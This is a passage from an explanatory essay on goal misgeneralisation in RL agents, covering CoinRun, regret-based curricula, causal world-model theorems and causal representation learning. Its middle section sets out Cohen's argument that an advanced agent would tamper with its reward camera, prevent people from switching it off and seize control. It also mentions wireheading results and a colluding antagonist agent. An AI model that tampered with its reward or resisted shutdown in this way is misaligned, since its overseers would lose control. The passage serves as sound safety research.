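- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, most levels had 3 keys and 10 chests. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and the proxy was to collect keys as well as chests.

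They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them, but it can reuse only levels that the random generator has already produced. ACCEL also makes random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could turn one distinguishing level into several but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

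Both methods require the best possible return in each level as an input. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a practical estimate, which was the highest return that any training run had achieved in that level, and an exact value from an algorithm that solved the maze.

| Game | Distinguishing levels needed by domain randomisation | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All generalised correctly at 1%, and some at lower shares |
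| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Generalised correctly at shares where domain randomisation failed |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL did very well with exact regret, but worse than domain randomisation with estimated regret |

ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The agents that failed under domain randomisation were still competent, as expected in goal misgeneralisation. They did well in ordinary levels and were good at reaching the corner or the dish when the cheese was elsewhere.

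These results qualify the 2 per cent finding from CoinRun. The share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needs varies widely even among simple games, so a developer cannot assume that a few displaced objects will be enough. Longer training made up for only part of the shortage. In Cheese on a Dish, with one distinguishing level in 1,000, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even after 1.5 billion steps, it did not perform as well as most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based methods, however, took about twice as long to run for the same number of training steps.

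Abdel Sadek and colleagues also repeated the test with cheese regions of different sizes. In the distinguishing levels, they placed the cheese only within a certain distance of the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomisation did poorly for every region size. The regret-based methods selected the distinguishing levels more often and sometimes prevented the failure, even though the agents had not trained with the cheese in every part of the maze.

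### When the regret estimate is wrong

The failure in Keys and Chests came from the practical estimate of regret, which depends on luck. In the CoinRun example, suppose the proxy policy hits a displaced coin in three out of ten attempts. Once a run has hit the coin, the highest return on record is 10 and the average is 3, so the estimate gives the correct regret of 7. If no run has hit it yet, the highest return and the estimated regret are both zero, and the adversary gains nothing by choosing the level.

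Keys and Chests is closer to the unlucky case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that chests are scarce in its distinguishing levels, so agents rarely get a high return there by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated the regret in those levels. ACCEL's flexibility seems to have made the problem worse, because it gave the adversary more ways to act on a misleading estimate.

One alternative is to train another agent for comparison. PAIRED (Dennis et al., 2020) trains a level generator together with two game-playing agents, an antagonist and a protagonist. The generator is rewarded for designing levels where the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails, and the gap between their scores serves as the estimate of regret. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the generator is supposed to test both agents fairly, but its objective also rewards it for helping the antagonist. The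 antagonist might collude by returning to states that the generator can identify. In that case, a large gap would no longer show that the protagonist was pursuing the wrong goal.

Work from 2026 treats regret estimation as unsolved. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. Its method instead favours levels that an agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. In CoinRun, this rule would select levels where the agent occasionally hits a displaced coin, but it would miss levels where the agent never found the reward. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also works on better estimates. No study from 2026 appears to have rerun the goal misgeneralisation experiments with these methods, so the 2025 results remain the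 main evidence.

Some failures had causes other than the estimate. PLR cannot replay a distinguishing level that its generator has never produced, and both methods became less reliable as such levels became rarer. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at each of 122 positions in one fixed maze, some otherwise successful agents failed at particular positions. The theorem rules out such failures only for policies close to the minimax optimum, and training did not always find one.

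### Correlations that nobody has noticed

The optimists point out that advice to vary the training data is of little use against a proxy the developers haven't thought of. A complex environment may contain thousands of regularities like the coin's place beside the wall, and the dangerous ones are probably the ones nobody has noticed.

Regret-based training answers part of this objection. The adversary searches for levels where the agent falls short, and an agent that pursues the wrong goal will fall short wherever that goal and the intended one diverge. The search doesn't require information that the wall is a proxy, or even that a proxy exists. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that the developers know the proxy or can recognise in advance a level that distinguishes the two goals.

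However, the adversary can search only the levels it can construct. In the usual formal definition, given in *COvolve* (2026), a space of levels consists of every setting of the parameters that the designers left open, such as the size of a grid or the position of its obstacles. If the designers of CoinRun had written "the coin is beside the wall" into the game as a fixed rule, no setting of the parameters would separate the coin from the wall. The proxy policy would then have zero regret in every available level, so the adversary could not expose it.

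In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, the regret-based methods misgeneralised like domain randomisation when the generator produced no levels that distinguished the goal from the proxy and the edits could not create any. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely or change the balance of keys and chests, ACCEL found distinguishing levels and prevented the failure, even though the original distribution contained none. The designers still had to make the cheese movable, but without needing to know that its position mattered.

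That is a much weaker requirement than listing every proxy, and it is easy to meet in a maze. It is harder to meet when a simulator leaves out the relevant feature, or when nobody can say what the reward should be once that feature changes. Language models could write environments that widen the range of levels, but this helps only if the new levels contain the right variation and the reward remains correct in them. The optimists' objection still holds for a correlation built into every available environment.

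The same mazes provide some evidence on whether representation matters when distinguishing levels are scarce. The agents misgeneralised even though their input had a separate layer for each kind of object, so they did not have to find the cheese in a picture. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers had deliberately repeated the dish's position in six layers and given the cheese only one. When they gave the dish a single layer too, even agents trained with domain randomisation became fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels, and adding layers made them more likely to pursue the dish. The regret-based methods performed about equally well however many layers the dish had.

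## The case that causal knowledge does not choose the goal

Sceptics doubt that an agent that learns what brings reward will therefore pursue it. The optimists and the advocates of better data both expect that it will, though they disagree about how an agent can learn this. An agent uses a causal model to predict what would follow from each action, but its goal determines which of those outcomes it tries to bring about. Two agents can therefore share a causal model and pursue different things.

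### Proxies that cause reward

A proxy can be a real cause of reward, as the keys were in Langosco and colleagues' maze of keys and chests. In the test levels, the agent kept collecting keys after it had enough for every chest.

If each chest takes one key and is worth one point, the most an agent can earn in a level is the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so each extra key was worth one more point. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worth nothing. An agent that had learned only that keys lead to reward, or how much a key added on average in training, would have learned something true but would still collect too many keys. To stop in time, it would need to know the whole mechanism, including the point at which extra keys stop helping, and no training level reached that point.

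The optimists can answer that an agent should value only direct causes of reward and treat everything else as a means. But the agent trained with keys and chests had evidence about the source of its reward, because picking up a key brought none and reward came only when a chest opened. In CoinRun, a developer could have rewarded the wall instead of the coin without changing anything the agent experienced, whereas rewarding keys instead of chests would have changed when the reward came. The agent trained with keys and chests still learned to gather keys and visit chests occasionally, so this result supports the sceptics better than the CoinRun result does. Advocates of better data can fairly reply that no training level penalised the agent for taking a surplus key, so training gave it no reason to leave one.

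Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned the proxy partly because it succeeds at the proxy more often than at the goal. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but left people caring more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. Food is a cause of fitness, as keys are a cause of open chests. Many people now understand how natural selection works, yet few of them try to have as many children as possible. The comparison is loose, because evolution acts on genes over generations while training adjusts a single network, but it is at least one case where people gained causal knowledge and kept the same goals.

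In the same maze, the agent also pursued a proxy that was an effect. The top right corner of the screen showed the keys it had already collected, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures while chests remained unopened. Causal learning deals with each kind of proxy differently.

| Place of the proxy | Example | What happens if someone changes only the proxy | Could causal learning rule it out? |
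|---|---|---|---|
| Correlate of reward | The dish that usually holds the cheese | Reward stays the same | Yes, given levels where dish and cheese are apart |
| Indirect cause of reward | Keys | Reward rises while keys are scarce | Only if the agent values direct causes alone |
| Effect of reward or of one of its causes | Pictures of collected keys | Reward stays the same | Yes, given a chance to see the pictures change on their own |
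| Direct cause of the reward signal | The reading of a sensor that measures success | The signal changes | No |

The last row is a problem for the view that learning causal variables keeps agents from pursuing proxies. A sensor's reading is an effect of what the developers care about, but it is also a cause of the number that the agent receives as reward.

### What produces the reward signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. They argue that such an agent can never distinguish a message about its goal from what the message describes. If its developers send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation could refute this.

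Michael Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward:

state of the world → number on the box → camera image → reward

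The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. In what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. Both models fit the past perfectly as long as nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and the reward will match the number on the paper.

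Optimists recommend this kind of experiment. Moving the coin away from the wall shows that reward depends on the coin, which gives the agent the intended goal. But covering the camera shows that reward depends on the image, and a learner that looked for the direct cause of its reward signal and found it would pick the image, leaving it with a worse goal than before.

One of the interviewers suggested blocking the camera a few times in training and telling the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that the developers would have to send that correction through some channel, such as a button. The proximal model would then become "reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button", and would fit the data again. A CoinRun level that separates the goal from its proxy can show which one is rewarded, because the reward in that level is correct, whereas in the camera example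 every correction becomes part of the signal whose meaning is in doubt. Cohen allows that repeated corrections might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would disregard it.

The argument rests on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises when information is worth paying for.
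3. It has no overwhelming bias in favour of the distal model.
4. Experiments that separate the two models cost it little.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough for some plan to give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people trying to stop it, in any contest that it is possible to win.

If all six hold, an agent with a long horizon will test the models, adopt the proximal one and do whatever best secures the camera. People might switch it off or cover the lens, so the best plan includes making sure they can't. Cohen concludes that such an agent would try to take over the world.

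A calculation makes the middle assumptions easier to judge. Suppose that honest work earns 0.8 per step under either model, and that covering the camera earns 1 under the proximal model and 0 under the distal one. The agent gives the proximal model a probability p and has T steps left. If it covers the camera once and then does whatever the result favours, its expected total is

$$p + (T-1)\,\big[p + 0.8(1-p)\big],$$

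while honest work throughout earns 0.8T. At p = 0.5, the experiment pays if more than four steps remain. At p = 0.001, it pays only if about 4,000 remain. A strong bias towards the distal model therefore protects the developers against an agent with a short horizon, but a long enough horizon overcomes it. The sum leaves out the risk of being caught, which would make the experiment less attractive.

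The argument clearly does not apply to some agents, such as Cohen's own example of a chess program. "Winning brings reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than a model with a planet, a computer and a simulated board, and it is hard to see how any pawn move could test the more complex model. A myopic agent, which considers only its next few rewards, would also have little reason to experiment.

### Replies to the argument

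In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter design an agent that violates the second assumption. The agent judges a plan by the lowest value that any sufficiently plausible model assigns to it. In the calculation above, the worst case for the experiment is that the distal model is true and the agent wastes a step, for a total of 0.8(T − 1). This is less than 0.8T however many steps remain, so the agent never covers the camera. The design works only if the agent still counts the distal model as plausible, and the same caution could keep it from trying things its developers would welcome.

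Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose current-RF (reward function) optimization, in which the agent judges the future by the reward function it has now, even if a plan would change that function later. Rewriting the function to give the maximum score therefore has no value by the agent's current standard. However, covering a camera changes the function's input, not the function itself, so it needs a separate remedy.

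Another objection is that trained agents do not pursue reward at all. On this account, reward selects agents but need not be something they seek. The interviewers at Hear This Idea, citing an essay by Alex Turner, put this to Cohen with an analogy to dog breeding. If a trainer breeds from the dog in each litter that does a trick best, later dogs may do the trick well without any interest in what the trainer was rewarding.

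Cohen's answer concerns agents that have to work out a new goal as they go. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, must treat the score as evidence of what it should do, find out what raises the score, and do it. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he argues that an agent that had learned this strategy in such games would at least consider the strategy elsewhere and find that it works.

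The answer is persuasive for agents like that, but the agents in the goal misgeneralisation experiments were different. The CoinRun policy took in only the screen. Reward adjusted the network during training but played no part in its decisions afterwards, so the agent had no signal to treat as evidence. When it ran past the coin, it showed that reward can shape an agent that does not pursue reward. Cohen and colleagues' argument is about more advanced systems, and how likely those are to meet all six assumptions is a matter of judgement. In the essay, Cohen gives a 10 per cent chance, deliberately biased towards optimism, that every dangerously advanced agent whose makers ignored the argument would happen to violate at least one assumption.

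Experiments provide little evidence so far. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) notes that researchers have discussed wireheading, the manipulation of the apparatus that measures reward, mostly in theory. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO could earn a limited amount of reward from a signal that their needs had been relieved. In both tasks they relieved the needs and left the task unsolved, although solving it was the better choice in every setting the researchers checked. A rational planner with a correct causal model would have solved the task. These agents came to pursue the signal through ordinary learning, so the result confirms the danger but not Cohen's account of how it arises.

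An agent that controls its own camera scores very well on its training signal, so it has more in common with the claw that fooled its human supervisors than with the CoinRun agent. Sceptics can use the argument to warn that better causal learning might fix one failure and cause another.

### Better predictions, same goal

Ngo and colleagues argue that causal knowledge can make goal misgeneralisation itself worse. They imagine an agent that plans with two learned models. The transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action. The reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts the reward in that state. PlaNet, a 2018 system, works roughly this way. At each step it predicts where many sequences of actions would lead, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and uses the totals to refine its plan.

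Improving the transition model should reduce capability failures, since the agent's plans will work more often. But if the reward model is biased, the agent will also get better at reaching the wrong outcome. In CoinRun, for example, an agent whose reward model favours the wall might keep falling into pits. Training it to better predict how jumps work would help it reach the wall.

Ordinary training makes it hard to follow the optimists' obvious answer to this thought experiment, which is to learn the causes of reward as carefully as the causes of everything else. The agent moves in every level, so every level provides new interventions on its position and new evidence about jumping, but only a level with a displaced coin provides evidence about whether the coin or the wall causes reward. More training in the original levels would therefore keep improving the transition model without correcting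 the reward model, and a causal method using the same levels would probably improve the two just as unevenly.

### What the world-model theorems establish

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. This theorem seems to settle the question in the optimists' favour.

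Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some features of a situation and makes one decision, which is scored by a utility function. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as moving an object some distance to the left. They assume that the best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed, and that the decision does not affect the variables that determine utility. For almost all such tasks, someone who knew the agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions could reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence utility. If the agent's regret is at most δ rather than zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

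The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent must choose the left or the right door, and a coin worth 10 lies behind one of them. Normally the coin is on the right with probability r, which the agent knows and an observer does not. The observer announces that with probability q somebody will put the coin on the left, and will otherwise leave it alone. The agent should switch from right to left when

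$$(1-q)\,r = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If it switches at q = 3/8, the observer can infer that r = 0.8. Richens and Everitt extend this idea to whole causal graphs.

Now suppose the agent's goal is to avoid the coin. It also changes doors at q = 3/8, but in the opposite direction. The two agents have identical causal knowledge and opposite goals, and the observer can recover that knowledge from either. The theorem takes the utility function as known and establishes what an agent must have learned to perform well on it. It does not cover how an agent comes to pursue one utility function rather than another.

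The theorem supports part of the optimists' case. An agent that reliably reached the coin after every such shift would need a causal model, and Richens and Everitt present this as a justification for causal representation learning. But the CoinRun agent doesn't meet the theorem's condition, since its regret is high once the coin moves. An agent that reliably reached the wall under every shift would also need a causal model. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best policy for any utility function over the variables it covers. An agent could therefore use the same model to reach the coin or the wall.

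Richens and Everitt caution that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data fails to identify, a point that advocates of better data would welcome. Their theorem also excludes games like CoinRun, where the agent's actions change the state that determines its reward. They expected that this restriction could be removed, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to such tasks.

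A second theorem drops the shifts and looks at agents that can pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a policy that receives a goal as an input, such as "reach this state, then that one". Suppose that for every goal with up to n steps of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition in the environment, to within

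$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent that is optimal for goals of up to 51 steps, the bound is 0.1. If the agent is only half as successful as it could be, the bound rises to about 0.14. Richens and colleagues extract the probabilities by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which one it attempts, since a competent agent will attempt the one more likely to succeed. They tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and it recovered the transitions with low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. They also prove that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception and need no world model.

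Here too, the developer types in the goal. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. None of the three derives the goal from the world model alone. Richens and colleagues also warn that their theorem establishes only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

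The 2025 result is weaker than the earlier one. To reach any goal on request, an agent needs to predict what each action will lead to, but it need not know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, because almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with either direction. Adapting to shifts does require knowing the direction. An agent could therefore follow every instruction in the training levels and still be unprepared for a level where the game placed the coin by a different rule.

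### The actor and the critic

The most direct evidence that an agent's behaviour can diverge from its evaluations comes from Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent. The agent uses PPO, which trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the present state, and PPO evaluates the actor's choices against that estimate.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by giving it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated how much each part of the image influenced the estimate. At the end of a level, the wall had at least as much influence as the coin.

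They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had pursued what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through. Instead, it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The critic had learned to value being near the wall as a proxy for getting the coin, and the actor had learned to run right as a proxy for reaching the wall.

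Langosco and colleagues infer that an agent might misgeneralise even if its critic had learned the true value of every state. They did not test this, because their critic was also wrong, but the way PPO works makes it plausible. Suppose the actor and the critic are separate networks, and the critic tracks only the coin. In the original levels, it can give the same estimates as a critic that tracks the wall, so the actor would receive the same updates from either and learn the same behaviour. The actor does not use the critic after training, so nothing would turn it back towards a displaced coin. If the two networks shared some layers, as they do in many agents, learning about the coin might also change the actor, though not necessarily enough to make it pursue the coin.

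The gap is narrower in an agent that plans as PlaNet does, because it uses its reward model to choose every action. If that model predicts reward from the coin alone, and the planner searches well, the agent will go to the coin wherever it is. Whether causal knowledge affects behaviour therefore depends on how the agent is built. A causal encoder attached to an ordinary actor gives much less assurance that the agent will pursue the right goal than a causal reward model inside a planner does.

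## Whether causal variables can be learned from an agent's experience

A planner can tie reward to the coin alone only if its encoding represents the coin separately. An agent that starts from pixels has to learn such an encoding, and images can guarantee that it will only when combined with the right kinds of change. The agent's training may lack those changes for the same reason that it leaves the goal ambiguous, which is a problem for the view that learning causal variables keeps agents from pursuing proxies for reward.

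### Independent factors that look the same when mixed

Suppose a game places the coin and the wall independently, which makes them easier to separate than in CoinRun. Let C and W be their positions, measured from the average and scaled so that both follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The probability density of a pair of positions is then

$$p(C,W)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(C^2+W^2)/2}.$$

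This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many levels is a round cloud of points. Now rotate the axes by an angle θ:

$$u = C\cos\theta - W\sin\theta,\qquad v = C\sin\theta + W\cos\theta.$$

A round cloud looks the same after rotation, so u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. A program could draw u and v at random, convert them to C and W, and render the same images with the same frequencies as the original game. The images therefore give no reason to prefer C and W to u and v, whatever the angle. At 45 degrees, u and v are the difference and the sum of the two positions, apart from scale. These are the mixed coordinates in which a preference for few variables excluded both the coin and the wall as goals.

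The same problem arises with distributions other than Gaussians. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix every factor into every part of an encoding without changing the distribution. For example, one can transform two uniformly distributed factors into Gaussians, mix them by rotation, and then reverse the transformation, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

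The theorem allows a method to succeed if its inductive bias happens to suit the data. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without labels for the true factors. They also could not confirm that better separation reduced how many examples later tasks needed. This weakens the optimists' efficiency argument somewhat, although Lachapelle and colleagues' theory predicts that benefit only for learners that prefer few variables. Locatello's team extended the study to 14,000 models and eight data sets in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) and reached the same conclusions.

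### What breaks the tie

Sequences of images can help because different factors may change at different speeds. Suppose the coin drifts slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between its positions at successive steps, while the wall jumps about, with a correlation of only 0.1, and neither affects the other. If u and v are the coordinates after rotating the axes by 45 degrees, the correlation between u at one step and v at the next is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4. A learner looking for parts that evolve independently would therefore reject u and v. If both objects drifted at the same speed, however, this correlation would be zero at every angle, and the learner could not tell the true axes from rotated ones. The method also goes wrong if the true variables influence each other over time, as causal variables often do.

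Data from several environments can also distinguish the positions C and W from the rotated variables u and v. Suppose C and W are independent in two environments. Both have a variance of 1 in the first, but the variance of C, the coin's position, is 4 in the second. With a rotation of 45 degrees, u and v are independent in the first environment but have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second.

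*Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (Li, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) applies a related idea to two variables, where A causes B. It uses two data sets in which B depends on A in the same way but A is distributed differently. The researchers mixed the variables by rotating them 45 degrees, and their encoder nearly undid the rotation after about 220 training iterations. That encoder had to learn only one angle, whereas an encoder for a game has to extract variables from a whole screen image.

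Interventions give more direct evidence. If someone holds the coin still while the wall varies, C stays constant but u and v both change. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes perfect interventions from imperfect ones. A perfect intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed distribution, so the variable no longer depends on its parents. An imperfect intervention changes the mechanism but leaves the variable dependent on its parents. Some methods need labels for which variable each intervention targeted, while others are designed to infer the target.

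Finally, a learner can compare two images of one scene, taken before and after an intervention. If the coin moves by 1 and the wall stays put, the pair (C, W) changes by (1, 0). In the coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, (u, v) changes by (0.71, 0.71). The true variables are the ones for which a typical intervention changes the fewest coordinates. Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (*Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, 2022) proved that such pairs can identify the variables under mild assumptions, even when the interventions are random and their targets are unrecorded. An agent rarely gets such pairs, because other things also move between frames.

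### Holding one variable still

In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem about images in which one variable stays fixed. Let z be the list of true variables and x = g(z) the image they produce. The theorem assumes that g is a polynomial and that different values of z always produce different images. The learner trains an autoencoder, in which an encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers ẑ and a decoder rebuilds the image from ẑ. The decoder must be a polynomial of the same degree as g.

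The proof has two steps.

1. If the autoencoder rebuilds every image perfectly, ẑ must be a linear mixture of the true variables plus a constant, ẑ = Az + c. To see why, take a single variable and a g of degree two. If ẑ were a quadratic function of z, then ẑ² would have degree four, but the image contains nothing above degree two.
2. The learner also receives a batch of images in which an intervention has fixed one variable, zᵢ, and it must keep one part of its encoding, ẑₖ, constant throughout the batch. By the first step,

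$$\hat z_k = a^\top z_{-i} + e\,z_i + b,$$

where z₋ᵢ stands for the other variables. These still vary, so ẑₖ can stay constant only if a = 0. That leaves ẑₖ = ezᵢ + b, which is the true variable apart from a shift and a change of scale.

The learner doesn't need to know which variable the intervention fixed, or at what value. One batch per variable is enough to identify all the variables, however they influence one another. Instead of running an experiment, one could select ordinary images that share a value, such as the same background colour, but someone has to know that they share it. If g is not a polynomial, the learner needs several batches per variable and recovers each variable only approximately.

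The theorem also requires the variables to vary freely enough to fill a region of space. The original CoinRun levels don't meet this requirement. If the coin and the wall always share a position, every level lies on the line C = W.

Ahuja and colleagues also show, more encouragingly for the optimists, that interventions are unnecessary if the range of values each variable can take does not depend on the others, even when the variables are correlated. If C and W have limited ranges, their possible values then fill a rectangle. The first step of the proof shows that the learned variables must be linear mixtures of the true ones, and the edges of the rectangle then reveal the directions of the true axes. A game that occasionally placed the coin at random could meet the condition on ranges. However, the theorem covers only which combinations are possible and does not establish how many examples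 a learner needs to notice the rare ones.

### Learning from an agent's actions

An agent's experience is a sequence of actions and observations, so the agent needs a method that learns causal variables from sequences. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) does this using labels that identify the variables intervened on at each step but don't give their new values. It sorts the numbers in its encoding into groups, one per causal variable, and predicts each group's next values from the previous encoding and only that variable's label.

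This usually requires somebody to know what the variables are before the method has found them. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) removes that requirement. Its inputs are the images and a record of the agent's action at each step, Rᵗ, such as the position of a robot arm. The method assumes that K causal variables change according to

$$p(C^t\mid C^{t-1},R^t)=\prod_{i=1}^{K}p\big(C_i^t\mid C^{t-1},I_i^t\big),\qquad I_i^t=f_i(R^t,C^{t-1}).$$

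Here Iᵢᵗ is 1 if the agent interacts with variable i at time t and 0 if it doesn't. Every variable therefore has one mechanism for when the agent interacts with it and another for when it doesn't. The learner has to work out which actions affect which variables. The formula allows variables to influence each other from one step to the next, but not within a step. The image must also contain enough information to recover every variable.

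Two mechanisms per variable are enough to break the tie between the true axes and the rotated ones. Suppose an interaction raises the average value of a variable from 0 to 1. With two variables and a rotation of 45 degrees, the averages are:

| The agent interacts with | C₁ | C₂ | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₁ only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| C₂ only | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
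| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

C₁ and C₂ each have two possible averages, but u and v each have three, so a single yes-or-no signal cannot describe either of them. If the agent only ever interacted with both variables or neither, the two middle rows would disappear. The average of u would then always be 0, v would have two averages, and u and v would again fit as well as C₁ and C₂.

The theorem behind BISCUIT therefore requires that each variable have a distinct pattern of interactions and that the effects of interacting vary enough. For example, an interaction might change the shape of a variable's distribution, or its effect might depend on the previous state differently for each variable. If these conditions hold, any model of this form that matches the true probabilities of the data recovers every variable, up to their order and an invertible change of scale for each.

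An agent can sometimes distinguish the causal variables using only a few different actions. If the current state does not affect which variables an action touches, ⌊log₂K⌋ + 2 actions can be enough for K variables. With n actions, each variable has a code of n binary digits, one for each action, showing whether that action touches it. If one action touches nothing, its digit is always 0. Excluding the all-zero code leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 usable codes, so four actions can distinguish up to seven variables. When the state affects which variables an action touches, the agent may need many more actions.

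In training, BISCUIT minimises the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z^t\mid x^t)}\big[\log p(x^t\mid z^t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{q(z^{t-1}\mid x^{t-1})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z^t\mid x^t)\,\|\,p(z^t\mid z^{t-1},R^t)\big)\Big].$$

The encoder q turns the image xᵗ into an encoding zᵗ. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the image. The second measures how far the new encoding is from the model's prediction, which is based on the previous encoding and the action. To make that prediction, the model compresses the action into one nearly binary signal for each number in the encoding. An encoding that mixed two variables would usually need more than one such signal per number, so it would be harder to predict.

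Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT in three simulated environments. They measured success by R², which is 1 when one part of the encoding predicts a causal variable perfectly and 0 when it predicts nothing. In the simplest environment, a robot arm touched coloured tiles, and BISCUIT recovered six variables from only four kinds of interaction and nine from five. In CausalWorld, where a robot with three fingers handles a cube, the average R² was 0.97, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 for three earlier methods. In iTHOR, a simulated kitchen with 18 causal variables, the average was 0.96, compared with 0.48 to 0.63.

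These are good results, but the comparison in CausalWorld overstates BISCUIT's advantage, because the earlier methods failed to reconstruct the robot and the cube at all. The researchers also treated the cube's position, rotation and velocity as one variable there, since the same touches affected all three.

The guarantees discussed so far depend on quite different kinds of data:

| Source | Data | Main assumptions | What the learner can recover |
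|---|---|---|---|
| Locatello and colleagues | Separate images | Independent factors | No guarantee |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Images, plus a batch with one variable fixed | Polynomial rendering; the other variables vary freely | The fixed variable, up to shift and scale |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Images before and after unknown interventions | Invertible rendering; each variable's value reveals its noise | Every variable, up to order and a change of scale |
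| Lippe and colleagues (CITRIS) | Sequences with labelled interventions | No variable's interventions determined by another's | The part of each variable that interventions change |
| Lippe and colleagues (BISCUIT) | Sequences with recorded actions | Two mechanisms per variable; distinct interaction patterns; varied effects | Every variable, up to order and a change of scale |

### When the coin and the wall go together

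BISCUIT separated most of the variables in the kitchen but failed on the two movable objects, an egg and a plate. Lippe and colleagues think this is because the two are closely related. They can't occupy the same place, and the agent can pick up only one at a time.

In a version of Pong that the same team built to test CITRIS, both paddles follow the ball. SlowVAE, an earlier method that assumes independent factors, similarly mixed up the two paddles, with an average R² of 0.61. CITRIS, which had labels for the interventions, reached 0.99. An agent playing Pong could also learn to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, so a correlation in the same game can cause errors in both a policy and an encoder.

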